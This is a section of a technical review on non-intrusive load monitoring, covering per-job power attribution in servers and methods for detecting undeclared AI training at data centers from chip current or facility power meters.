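3. For each job, WattScope chooses a neural network from a library, according to the type of job. The network estimates the job's power from the total, much as Kelly and Knottenbelt's networks did for a kettle.

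The second step removes most of what makes NILM hard, because WattScope mainly has to measure the jobs, not detect or name them.

The study used records of 2.7 million virtual machines, with readings every five minutes. Each job tended to draw little power, and many were steady or repeated a regular pattern. In a house, a load that never changes is nearly impossible to find. But if the scheduler has reported that a steady job is present, its power is among the easiest to estimate, because the network only has to learn the job's usual level.

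WattScope's errors were often below about 10% of a job's power. The error was about 9% across 1,100 servers that ran around 40 jobs each, but it reached 22% in a test with five jobs. Accuracy therefore depends on how much each job's power varies as well as on the number of jobs.

A low error is also easier to achieve on steady jobs. If a job alternates between 9.2 and 10.8 watts, a program that always answers 10 watts has an error of 8% without using the meter. An error of 9% on mostly steady jobs may therefore be weak evidence that a method can follow changes in power.

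A more basic limitation is that nobody had measured the power of each virtual machine. The researchers calculated the "true" power from processor and memory use, so the test shows how well the networks recover the output of a formula. The 9% does not include any error in the formula. The researchers also did not evaluate the step that chooses a network for each job, although a wrong choice could affect every later estimate.

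Most of the jobs were ordinary cloud work, which differs greatly from a large AI run. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training typically keeps thousands of accelerators at or near their rated power for days to months. A site's power can also drop from nearly full to 20% or 25% within seconds and recover just as quickly. A 15-second drop of that size would lower a five-minute average by less than 4%. Readings as infrequent as WattScope's would lose much of the detail that might distinguish one AI workload from another.

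### Why jobs on one server do not simply add up

NILM assumes that the power draws of individual loads add up to the total. That is a good approximation for separate servers but a poor one for jobs that share a server. *FaasMeter* (Rehman, Fuerst and Sharma, 2024) ran one, four and eight copies of the same cloud function, a small program that a provider runs on request. Energy per run fell as the number of copies rose, because the copies shared the server's idle power.

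For example, suppose that a server draws 100 watts when idle and that each copy of a function adds 20. A single copy appears to use 120 watts. With eight copies, the server draws 260 watts, or 32.5 per copy. The function's "true" power could be 120, 32.5 or 20 watts, depending on how one chooses to assign the idle power. Any ground truth for jobs that share a machine, including WattScope's formula, depends on such a choice.

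Rehman and colleagues divide the shared power using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that gives each participant the average amount it adds over every order in which the participants could join. In the example, each of the eight copies gets 32.5 watts.

FaasMeter, a system by Rehman and colleagues, takes the power of the whole server and a log of when each function started and stopped. Functions often last less than a second, and hundreds may run together, so no meter reading covers just one of them. But the same function runs many times alongside different functions, and FaasMeter uses this repetition to estimate the function's typical energy use. To check the estimates, Rehman and colleagues ran nearly identical workloads and measured how much energy a function added. FaasMeter's estimates were within 1% of these measurements.

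This validation is stronger than WattScope's because it relies on measured energy. Rehman and colleagues also point out that developers of such tools usually compare total estimated power with total measured power, which does not show whether the tools assign each program the right share.

Other recent work shows how easily the shares go wrong:

- *Container-level Energy Observability in Kubernetes Clusters* (2025) tested Kepler, a tool that assigns a server's power to containers, which are packaged programs that share the machine. Kepler assigned power to containers that were not running.
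- *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances* (2025) examined Nvidia A100 GPUs that several users shared. No single model trained in advance worked across different workloads. Models built for the particular workload, using activity readings from each user's part of the chip, were significantly more accurate.
- *GreenPipe* (2026) estimates the power of containers that run AI inference, but its researchers could not check the individual estimates, because their meter measured only the whole machine.

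*The Energy Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that an external meter can support this kind of accounting on an Nvidia computer that lacks the necessary internal counters, though with coarser results. The method still needs data on scheduling and on how busy the machine is.

The same dependence appears at the scale of a whole site. In *Data Center Load Reductions*, Albustami, Taha and colleagues (2026) studied sudden drops of hundreds or thousands of megawatts at the point where data centers connect to the grid. Such a drop can mean that the computers have less work or that the site has switched to its backup supply. In a simple steady-state model, the two causes can produce identical voltage and current at the connection. The brief transition between power levels may distinguish them, if the recorder is fast enough and the drop is large compared with the noise. When the transition doesn't distinguish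 them, they add workload data to estimate how much of the site stayed connected.

### Recognizing a program from its power

If the scheduler's information is missing or untrustworthy, the analyst has to infer the job from its power use instead. Supercomputer operators have tried this partly because users sometimes run unapproved programs. In 2014, for instance, researchers were caught mining digital currency on a supercomputer belonging to the US National Science Foundation.

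Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, put one sensor on the power supply to a rack of 36 servers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and recorded the current 120 times a second. They ran a dozen benchmark programs, which imitate common scientific calculations, 50 times each with the same input. They cut the recordings into two-second windows, described each group of four windows by features such as its variability and dominant frequencies, and trained a classifier to identify the benchmark. Two benchmarks finished too quickly to use. The table shows the results for the other ten when each ran alone.

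| Program | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic multigrid solver, plasma simulation and finite-element code (same result for each) | 100% | 100% |
| Block tri-diagonal solver | 94% | 97% |
| Lower-upper solver | 89% | 100% |
| Penta-diagonal solver | 94% | 84% |
| Multigrid solver | 100% | 55% |
| "Embarrassingly parallel" code | 51% | 76% |
| Integer sort | 17% | 100% |
| Conjugate gradient solver | 50% | 3% |

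The three programs with perfect scores drew much more current than the rest. The classifier often confused the conjugate gradient solver with the "embarrassingly parallel" code, whose current was almost constant and had no pattern to recognize. It also labeled parts of most other programs as integer sort, so about five in six of its integer-sort labels were wrong.

Racks normally run several jobs at once. Copos and Peisert imitated this by adding recordings of other programs to the target's recording, starting at random points. Adding recordings is more defensible for a rack than for a shared server, because each server in the rack runs only one job at a time. Accuracy fell as they added programs, and false alarms increased more than misses did. With ten other programs in the mixture, the finite-element code still had precision and recall of about 93%, while the penta-diagonal solver's scores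 fell sharply. Identification stays most accurate for large jobs, which is encouraging for finding a job that dominates a site.

Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues (*Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, 2021) repeated the approach on a single IBM server. They ran six benchmarks from the same family and measured power at the wall socket 200 times a second. The F1 score was 98%, even though the six included the pair that Copos and Peisert's classifier had confused. The likely reasons for the high score are that the meters covered one server instead of 36 and that the researchers tuned the method to this machine.

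The score fell to about 85% in a second test, which used versions of the benchmarks that divide the work differently and varied the number of parallel processes. Accuracy improved when Köhler and colleagues gave each number of processes its own label. They could also tell the two versions of the benchmarks apart with an F1 of 88%, although both perform the same calculations. A power signature is therefore specific to a program, its settings and the machine it runs on, and a change of software can alter it even if the purpose stays the same. Köhler and colleagues ran only one job at a time and left mixtures of jobs to future work.

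The methods in both studies could recognize only programs from their training data. Granados, Probst and colleagues (2016) tried to loosen this limit by dividing each recording into phases and matching each phase to a known program, which should help with new combinations of familiar work. They used 388 recordings from 21 benchmarks. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) released a larger set of labeled examples, consisting of monitoring logs from known jobs on a supercomputer, so that other researchers could compare their methods.

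### Jobs that were not in the training data

In *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads* (2024), Karimi, Sattar and colleagues studied a year of real jobs on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Summit measures the power of every server and runs only one job on each, so they did not need disaggregation. They used the scheduler's logs to find each job's servers and averaged those servers' power over ten-second intervals.

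Nobody had labeled the jobs by purpose, so Karimi and colleagues grouped them by the shape of their power use, such as the size and frequency of its swings. They sorted about 60,000 of roughly 200,000 jobs into 119 classes and excluded the rest, which did not fit any group or fell into groups that were too small or too mixed. The classifier was 93% accurate with 17 classes and 86% accurate with all 119, but these figures apply only to the 30% of jobs that were easiest to group.

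To handle new kinds of job, the system labels a job unknown if it is too far from the center of the nearest known class. In tests that left some classes out of training, this step was 87% to 93% accurate. Every three or four months, the system would search the unknown jobs for new groups, and a person would decide whether to add them as classes.

Karimi and colleagues also trained on the early months of the year and tested on later ones, which is closer to how an operator would use the system.

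| Months of training data | Known classes, next week | Known classes, next three months | Unknown classes, next three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 66% | 90% |
| 3 | 79% | 66% | 85% |
| 6 | 90% | 64% | 89% |
| 9 | 87% | 49% | 82% |

They describe these accuracies as significantly high. That is fair for the unknown classes, but a classifier trained on nine months of data put about half of the later jobs from known classes into the wrong class. Training on a longer history did not prevent the decline, possibly because it also added more classes to confuse. A monitor for AI data centers would probably need frequent retraining too, since AI hardware and software change quickly.

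A job's class is also weak evidence of its purpose. On Summit, most machine-learning jobs and most aerodynamics jobs were compute-intensive and drew high power. An analyst who knew only that a job belonged to this category could not tell whether it was training a model or simulating a wing. Ten-second averages would also hide most power fluctuations that repeat more often than every ten seconds.

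*Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) groups 18 GPU workloads, including AI models and physics simulations, by their power use. It takes the readings above half of the chip's rated power and calculates the share that falls into each narrow band up to twice the rating. It treats workloads with similar shares as similar. In a test on 11 workloads, the researchers left out one at a time and used the known workloads most like it to predict how its power use would respond to limits on the chip's speed. The average error was 4%.

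This is a good result on unfamiliar jobs, but the task was to predict power, so the match did not need to come from the same field. The power profile also discards the order of the readings. A job that alternates between high and low power every second has the same profile as one that does so every minute, so an analyst could not tell from the profile how often AI training iterations repeat.

All of these researchers worked with operators who wanted the monitoring to succeed and had no reason to hide anything. The researchers also had accurate records of which jobs ran on which machines. Copos and Peisert, who aimed to catch misuse, note that a user could try to make one program's power use resemble another's, but they did not test this.

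## Detecting AI training from power measurements

The rate at which training steps repeat is the most useful clue in the power signal for a verifier who cannot trust the operator's job records, because thousands of chips run the steps in sync. Researchers have looked for signs of training on the supply cable of a single chip and, in simulation, at the meter for a whole facility.

### Power during training and inference

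In each training step, the chips calculate at high power and then wait while they exchange results. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for AI racks, reports that an H100's power falls by about 80% almost instantly when the chip pauses to communicate.

Across a large job, these pauses add up to power swings of tens of megawatts. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the swings occur between once every 20 seconds and once a second. One load profile reproduced in the paper alternates between 50% and 100% of the rated load every second. Smaller fluctuations, 5 to 30 times a second, can occur during the high-power part of each cycle.

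Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, recorded the power use of complete jobs on up to 16 servers with four H100s each, taking ten readings a second from the processors' own counters. When they fine-tuned a language model, power rose for about three minutes while the software loaded the model, then fluctuated rapidly with occasional lulls. When they trained an image generator on 16 servers, power ranged from about 12 to 48 kilowatts. The swings were widest when training paused for the model to generate test images, so a large swing is not always a training step.

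Inference has two main phases, prefill, in which the chips process the user's prompt, and decode, in which they generate the answer piece by piece. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) reports that a GPU draws 80% to 90% of its rated power during prefill and 40% to 60% during decode. A busy server handles many requests at once, some in each phase, so its power rises and falls with the number of active requests and has no fixed rhythm.

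These power levels overlap with those of training. A chip that draws 85% of its rating could be training a model or reading a long prompt, so a single reading is weak evidence of either. Patterns over hours are somewhat more informative. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* describes training as a fairly constant load from one hour to the next, while inference load varies with users' daily and weekly activity. But a site that serves customers worldwide, or runs batches of inference overnight, might also have a constant load.

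### Why it matters that chips work in step

When chips raise and lower their power together, their swings add directly. If each of N chips swings by a watts, the total swings by N · a. Independent fluctuations partly cancel, because at any moment some chips are rising while others are falling. Their variances add instead, so the typical size of the total fluctuation is:

√(a² + a² + … + a²) = a · √N

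If 10,000 chips each swing by 100 watts, their total power swings by 1 megawatt when they work in step and by about 10 kilowatts when they vary independently. If each chip draws 500 watts on average, those swings are 20% and 0.2% of the chips' total power. The ratio between the two swings grows with the number of chips, from about 100 at 10,000 chips to more than 300 at 100,000.

The measurements by Vercellino and colleagues fit the first case. The standard deviation of a job's power grew in proportion to the number of servers, so a job on 16 servers varied about eight times as much as one on two. If the servers had varied independently, the larger job would have varied only 2.8 times as much. However, the largest job used just 64 GPUs. The standard deviation also covers the whole run, including times when all the servers paused together for testing, so it does not isolate the training steps.

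Wilkins and colleagues found the opposite pattern for inference when they simulated a site with 240 servers, each answering its own stream of requests. The standard deviation of power was 0.583 times the average for one server and 0.127 times for the site. If the servers' power had varied independently, the site's figure would have been about 0.04. The remaining variation probably comes mostly from the daily cycle in demand, which the servers share. Real requests may also arrive in waves that reach many servers at once, which would make the site's power less smooth than in the simulation.

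Power engineers study these swings because they can disturb the grid. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates that 100,000 H100s training together would produce a 66.7-megawatt swing at the grid connection with every training step. A swing that large should be easy to measure, but it is harder to show that training caused it.

### From the chips to the facility meter

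Servers use 60% to 90% of a data center's electricity, according to Krajacic and colleagues. Most of the rest goes to cooling and to losses in the equipment that converts and distributes power. These losses rise and fall roughly with the load, so they preserve the rhythm of training. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes the same synchronized step at the racks, the substation and the grid connection.

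Other equipment changes the signal more. Many data centers have an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which runs the servers on batteries when the grid fails. Some UPS designs always sit between the servers and the grid, and their controls and storage can smooth the fluctuations before they reach the meter. The rack supply in *EasyRider* does this deliberately to protect the grid, spreading power changes that take milliseconds over thirty seconds or more. A facility meter would then record almost no trace of a rhythm that repeats every second. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in step with the training to keep the load flat.

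Cooling power changes slowly, lags the computing load, and also depends on the weather. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta data center with 83,000 GPUs. Its planners reserved about a tenth of the power at each main switchboard for cooling and other mechanical equipment, but in summer this equipment sometimes briefly needed more than they had estimated. Such changes matter to a verifier who compares the site's total energy with the computing the operator has declared, but they hardly affect a search for a pattern in power use that repeats every second.

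Meta also found that the power supplies in its racks consistently overstated power use. It corrected their readings using sensors on the panels that feed several racks. These sensors are closer to where a verifier's meter would probably be.

Some equipment also causes regular fluctuations in power use. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* lists pumps, chillers and power controllers among the sources of fluctuations that repeat every one to ten seconds, as those from many training runs do. It also describes an oscillation of about 14.7 cycles a second in Northern Virginia that investigators in 2025 traced to one data center campus. The frequency matched the control circuits of a UPS or a similar power converter.

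Other jobs add their own fluctuations. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) points out that the swings of several training jobs can reinforce or offset one another, depending on how their steps line up. Two jobs with slightly different step times would drift in and out of alignment, so their total swing would grow and shrink even if neither job changed.

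### Classifying the work of a single chip

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided all of this equipment by measuring next to the chip. They clamped a probe around the cables that supply one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 recordings cover 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each model ran inference and three kinds of training, with ten recordings of each. The other recordings are of 25 workloads unrelated to AI, including an idle chip.

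Thirty features describe each recording. Most measure how the fluctuations are spread across frequencies, and none depends on how much current the chip draws overall. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, first decides whether the work is AI and then whether it is training or inference. On models left out of its training data, the classifier was 97% accurate, with an average F1 score of 0.955 across the three classes.

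Training stands out mainly because of the optimizer update, which inference lacks. The speed of the chip's memory probably limits this step, so the current fluctuates less than during the forward and backward passes. The fluctuations useful for detection are mostly below 20 kHz, and the classifier did almost as well when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256.

These results are strong evidence that a chip's current reveals training, at least on this chip. The classifier has not been tested on a different H200 or on another type of chip. The test also made detection slightly easier, because every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update.

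The 97% figure does not carry over to a building. The probe responds only to fluctuations faster than 34 cycles a second, while a meter that takes ten readings a second cannot properly capture fluctuations faster than five cycles a second. Power supplies are also most likely to filter out the fast fluctuations that the probe detects.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* tested far more hardware with much less frequent readings. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of each GPU's built-in measurements once a second, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Their 1,404 runs used nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the latest data center accelerators. The classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and mislabeled 3.1% of the other work as training.

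Only one of the nine measurements is power, so the study doesn't show how well power alone would do. When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on one model of data center GPU and tested it on another, accuracy stayed above 90%. When they trained it on a consumer GPU and tested it on a data center one, accuracy often fell below 50%, worse than chance on a yes-or-no question. A verifier would therefore need to train the classifier on examples from hardware similar to the chips at the site.

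### Learning only the declared work

Both classifiers learn from examples of training, so they may fail on kinds of training those examples did not include. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested an approach that needs no examples of training. The operator declares what a chip will run, the verifier records that work on the same chip, and a program flags anything that looks different from that recording.

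Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling. The detection program is an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the recorded examples at random. Unusual examples are separated from the rest after fewer splits, so the fewer splits it takes to isolate a new stretch of current, the higher its score.

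The threshold is the level exceeded by 5% of a second set of recordings of declared work. The program checks a five-second window every second and raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows are above the threshold.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 episodes of undeclared training that Kimpson scored, typically within three seconds of the first training step. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Most of that time was idling, for which this is a good result. Only about half an hour was decode, so the true false-alarm rate on decode could be as high as six an hour.

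The program learns only what the recorded work looks like, so it gives any legitimate work missing from the recordings a score similar to training's. Prefill and decode are both ordinary inference, but the chip's calculating speed limits prefill and its memory speed limits decode, so they draw current differently. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings, the program flagged every window of prefill.

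Kimpson also tried recordings that contained only decode, as might happen if inspectors forgot to record an idle chip. The table compares three versions of the check on the test day.

| Work the program learned from | Work used to set the threshold | Undeclared training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | Caught all 188 episodes | One alarm, while idle |
| Decode | Decode | 164 of 188 episodes began during an existing alarm | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
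| Decode | Decode, idle | Missed all 188 episodes | No alarms |

The second version is useless as a monitor, but its constant alarms at least show the verifier that something is wrong. The third version fails without any warning. The program had not learned what idling looks like, so it scored the idle recordings as highly unusual. Those scores raised the threshold, so training went unflagged. A verifier can detect this failure by running known training on the chip. The working version flagged all of it, and the third flagged 0.17%.

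An alarm from this program means only that the chip ran undeclared work. During undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, the program was in alarm 99.8% of the time. An inspector would still have to find out what had run, and the explanation might be an innocent mistake.

Keeping the recordings complete would be harder at a real site, because an operator that serves many models under changing demand would have far more to declare. Kimpson did not test how the amount of recording would grow. One session is also not enough, since in a smaller test, a reference recorded on a single day flagged 29% of the decode windows from other days.

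### Following the rhythm at the facility meter

Kimpson and colleagues developed a detector that looks for the iteration cadence in a facility's total power. They did not have power measurements from a large training site, so they simulated them.

The training signal comes from a model that Ko and Zhu (2025) built to study the signal's effects on the grid, in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. Each run has a rate between 0.5 and 1.5 steps a second, and individual steps vary in length by about 10%. Power is high for 55% to 80% of each step and then drops by about 30% while the chips communicate.

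Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift to the cadence. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheated chip or congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours. They modeled inference as random fluctuations plus short pulses for incoming prompts. They then generated five-minute recordings, with 20 readings a second, of sites dominated by either training or inference, with smaller jobs in the background.

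The detector first turns each five-minute recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency over time. It cuts the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures the fluctuation at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. A steady training run appears as a bright line across the chart, while the fluctuations from inference are spread over the whole frequency range.

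Each value is then compared with the typical value in its own frame:

L(k, j) = ln S(k, j) − ln (median of S in frame j)

Here S(k, j) is the strength of the fluctuation at frequency k in frame j. This step prevents a general rise in fluctuations from looking like a rhythm.

Next, the detector searches for the path across the chart that best follows a bright line. A path picks one frequency kⱼ in each frame, and its score is:

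V = (1/36) · [Σ L(kⱼ, j) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|]

The second sum subtracts one point for every step up or down in frequency between frames, so the path can follow a drifting cadence but cannot jump freely between bright spots. A Viterbi search, like those used for household appliances, finds the best of the 23³⁶ possible paths without trying them all.

Suppose the training rhythm is 7.4 times as strong as the typical fluctuation in every frame, so L is 2. If the cadence stays constant, V is also 2. If it moves by one frequency step from each frame to the next, the penalty subtracts almost one point per frame and V is about 1.03. If it moves by two steps each time, the penalty cancels nearly the whole score, and the search will probably choose another path.

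The last step compares V with a threshold, because even pure inference has a best path, though it only connects chance fluctuations. Kimpson and colleagues scored simulated sites without a dominant training job and set the threshold at the level that 1% of them exceeded. In their illustrations, the threshold is about 0.91, and an inference recording scores 0.73.

### Detection rates

The table shows the share of training runs that two methods detected at a 1% false-alarm rate. Drift is how far the cadence typically is from its starting value, in steps per second.

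| Drift in the cadence | Path-following detector | Best fixed-frequency test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 59% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 23% |

The detector still caught 99% of runs at a drift of 0.8 and 96% at 1.5, which is as large as the fastest cadence in the simulation. The fixed-frequency test relies on one sharp peak in the spectrum. When the cadence moves, the fluctuation spreads over many frequencies and the peak disappears. A second fixed-frequency test caught no more than 3% of runs at any drift, even with no drift. It works only if the steps keep exact time for the whole five minutes, so it failed when their length varied by 10%.

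Kimpson and colleagues also built a benchmark that used the average spectra of both kinds of simulated site, which no real verifier would have. The benchmark detected every run, so the detector came within four percentage points of it. Disguising the runs lowered detection in some cases, as in the single-chip studies, and reduced the operator's computing efficiency.

The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it rests on 200 simulated recordings without a dominant training run, of which at most two could exceed the threshold. The true rate might easily be twice as high. A monitored site would also produce five-minute recordings all day, so even a low rate could cause repeated false alarms.

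### The least demanding meter that works

Kimpson and colleagues repeated the test with slower meters and found that the detector needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. At one reading every two seconds, it was no better than chance. Most meters in the household studies would be too slow, but the meter Kimpson and colleagues expect at a data center would be more than fast enough.

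One-second averages hide training steps that last one second, just as one-minute averages hid the cycling of the heating element in the earlier example. For a fluctuation that repeats f times a second and a meter that averages over τ seconds, the share of the fluctuation that survives is:

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

Averaging power over half a second preserves 90% of the swing caused by training steps at 0.5 steps a second, 64% at one step a second and 30% at 1.5. Averaging over one second removes the swing entirely at one step a second. With one-second averages, the detector caught only 32% of runs, even when the meter reported 20 times a second.

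A meter that takes two readings a second can correctly show only cadences up to one step a second, and half of the simulated range is faster than that. The detector still works because of aliasing, which makes a cadence of 1.3 steps a second appear as a false line at 0.7 on the chart. Many good meters filter out fast fluctuations before sampling, which would remove those faster cadences. Such a meter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the full range.

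Relying on aliasing can lead a verifier to mistake other equipment for a training run, because fast oscillations from that equipment also fold into the search range. If a meter took two instantaneous readings a second, the 14.7-cycle oscillation in Virginia would also appear at 0.7 cycles a second, like a training run. Averaging each reading over half a second would remove about 96% of the oscillation. Faster meters cost little and make this mistake less likely, so a verifier has little reason to install the slowest meter that would work.

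The detector's performance also depends on the equipment between the chips and the meter. The main results assume that the power passes through this equipment unchanged. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated equipment that suppressed at least 90% of the fluctuation near the middle of the search range, detection fell to between 45% and 63%.

### Periodic work that is not training

The detector finds a rhythm and cannot determine what causes it. Kimpson and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving three more elaborate classifiers a set of look-alike loads. All three had separated ordinary training from inference perfectly. They then labeled at least 97% of the recordings of each of these loads as training:

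- a non-AI calculation with a training-like cycle
- a power controller that switches up and down every two and a half seconds
- an inference service whose requests arrive in regular waves
- a program that calculates the changes to a model's parameters but never applies them
- a program that runs every step of training and then discards the result

A better classifier would not solve this, because Dong and colleagues derived an upper limit of 50% on accuracy when two loads produce the same signal. Even the single-chip methods have this problem, because the optimizer update they use as a sign of training also occurs in the last of these programs, which does not train a model.

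The first three loads are the practical concern, since an honest operator might run them. Some ordinary inference could also draw power in a regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues mention servers that only run prefill under constant demand, and large offline batches of evaluations. Their simulated inference includes neither, so a real site that did this work could have a false alarm rate far above 1%.

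Hardware also produces rhythms. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured a fluctuation of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second from the chip's own power management. It appeared whenever the load varied over time. This fluctuation should matter less at a large site because the controllers on different chips are not synchronized. Across 10,000 chips, their combined fluctuation would grow about 100-fold, while that of a synchronized training run would grow 10,000-fold.

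Rhythms from shared equipment, such as a cooling plant or a central UPS, would not shrink in this way. Kimpson and colleagues propose that the verifier keep a list of known rhythms for each facility, as physicists do for gravitational-wave detectors. Compiling the list would require access to the site, and a training run whose power use varied at one of the listed frequencies would be hard to distinguish from the equipment.

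### Simulated signals and synchronized runs

All the facility results come from simulations. Ko and Zhu took their figures for training from published measurements, and report that the simulated signals look like public recordings and match the experience of data center engineers. They could not check the match numerically because companies keep facility measurements private. The simulated drop of about 30% in each step is smaller than many of the swings others have reported, so in that respect detection may be harder in the simulations than in real facilities.

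The inference model has weaker support. Kimpson and colleagues designed it from descriptions of how inference software schedules its work, and they have not compared it with measurements. They deliberately made it noisy, as if a single service ran the whole site. The simulation by Wilkins and colleagues suggests that the combined power use of many independent servers would be much smoother, which would make training easier to see. But the false-alarm rate also depends on whether real inference contains steady rhythms, and a model built without them cannot be used to find out. Kimpson and colleagues recommend setting the threshold from recordings of the facility itself at times when the verifier knows that no training is running.

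The planned next step is to record real training on many GPUs with an external meter. A single GPU is a poor substitute, since the cadence changed the power of one busy A100 by only about 0.4% when it had no other GPUs to wait for.

The detector also looks only for a dominant training run whose chips work in step, at 0.3 to 1.7 steps a second. Krajacic and colleagues report power swings as slow as one every 20 seconds (0.05 a second), which the detector would not search for. A verifier could extend the range downward, but measuring slower rhythms takes longer frames, which makes a drifting cadence harder to follow. If the chips do not keep in step, their power fluctuations partly cancel and the line on the chart fades.

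The rules at a site may also allow some training, such as fine-tuning or runs below a certain size. These runs have cadences too, so the detector would find them, but it would not show which run a cadence belongs to or how much computing that run has used. Kimpson and colleagues note that estimating a run's size would require the site's total energy use, which sets only a loose limit on the computing done if the operator is trying to mislead.

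## What household results imply for data centers

Researchers have tested NILM in houses for four decades, but Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tried their detector on a real facility. How well household accuracy predicts accuracy in data centers depends on how similar the two problems are, and most studies deal with only one of them.

*WattScope* is the main exception. Its developers expected server power to be easier to split than household power. Many computing jobs seem to run on timers, while a refrigerator's cycle changes with the weather and its owner's habits. Programs also use a server's processor and memory in many different ways, but most household loads resemble one another because they are heating elements, motors or both. But the number and kinds of programs on a server are not fixed, which makes servers harder in one respect than houses, with their common set of appliances.

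That comparison concerns ordinary cloud jobs, many of which repeat their patterns over hours or days, and WattScope uses information from the scheduler. The table extends the comparison to an outside verifier looking for one large training run. This extension is an inference from separate studies, none of which tested both problems.

| | House | Data center | Easier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which appliances are on, and how much power does each use? | Is the dominant job training or inference? | Data center |
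| Target's share of power | Often small; unmetered loads alone took 6% to 97% of the total in 17 buildings | 90% of the AI work's peak power in simulations | Data center, if the assumption holds |
| Time the target runs | 0.27% of the time for a microwave in the median REFIT house, 34% for a refrigerator | Days to months | Data center |
| Synchrony | Appliances mostly switch independently | Thousands of chips change power together | Data center |
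| Number of loads | Up to 23 at once in one British house | Thousands of chips, but perhaps only a few large jobs | Data center for a dominant job, house for a small one |
| Labeled examples | 31 houses in the three main public datasets | Single chips and servers; companies keep whole-site recordings private | House |
| Rate of change | Appliances last for years | Chips, software and AI models change often | House |
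| Interests of the metered party | Residents are mostly indifferent | The operator may want to mislead | House |

In the table, the signal makes a data center easier to monitor than a house, but what the verifier knows about the site makes it harder. Some of the data center's advantages are assumptions. For example, *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* describes the dominant job's share as an educated estimate, not a measurement. A smaller share may be enough for detection. In one simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, three classifiers caught every training run that made up half of the metered load, with unrelated work making up the rest. But a site that rents its chips to many customers might have no dominant job, and monitoring it would be more like monitoring a house.

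### Large, regular loads were the easy ones

In houses, how well monitoring worked depended more on the appliance than on the method. In Ombiro's experiment, the appliance accounted for 38% of the variation in F1, the input features for 13%, and the algorithm for 8%. The appliances that researchers tracked best, such as Pihala's boiler and the water heaters in the Oregon field trial, drew a lot of power in a simple pattern. A frontier training run, meaning one that produces a developer's most capable model, uses a larger share of its site's power than most appliances use of a house's, and it repeats the same step for weeks.

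A dominant training run should also be easier to find as a site grows, because its chips work in sync. Household methods, by contrast, lose accuracy as a building gains more loads.

Some evidence from real facilities suggests that repeating power swings caused by computing can be detected on the grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reviews 160 documents on how data centers behave as electrical loads. One describes a year of high-speed grid measurements by the utility Dominion, which found a power swing that repeated about 0.4 times a second. Engineers first mistook it for a stability problem, then traced it to a cycle in the computing work. That frequency is within the range that Kimpson and colleagues search. Their main simulations assume that such a swing passes through the site's power equipment unchanged. The grid recorders that utilities use typically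 report 30 or 60 times a second, far more often than the two readings a second that the detector needs.

This is encouraging, but it supports only part of what a verifier would have to show. The review presents the swing as an example of what synchronized AI training can do to the grid, but inference requests that arrive in regular waves could produce a similar cycle. A chip's own power management can also fluctuate at a similar rate, so the frequency alone doesn't show that training caused the swing.

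Varied training data may also partly solve the problem of unfamiliar hardware. Classifiers trained on a single GPU model sometimes failed on another, but *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* reports at least 99% accuracy on each GPU model when Rahman and Tajdari trained on the other eight. A classifier that relies on power alone may transfer less well.

The strongest advantage may be legal. Household researchers could not stop families from buying appliances that were missing from the training data, but Kimpson points out that an agreement could require a data center operator to declare every workload, so that any undeclared workload would count as an anomaly. The verifier could also have the operator run known jobs to calibrate the meter, provided that someone made sure nothing else was running.

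### Familiar loads were the easy ones too

Boilers and water heaters were familiar as well as large and regular, and little else in the house behaved like them. Accuracy fell when researchers moved their methods to new houses, where, as Liu and Fan point out, appliance models, background loads and people's habits all differ. In a data center, the counterparts are the chips, the other jobs and customers' demand.

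These differences probably also appear faster in data centers. A refrigerator often lasts more than a decade, so a signature learned from one remains useful for years. On the Summit supercomputer, a classifier trained on nine months of jobs misclassified about half of the later jobs from classes it had been trained on.

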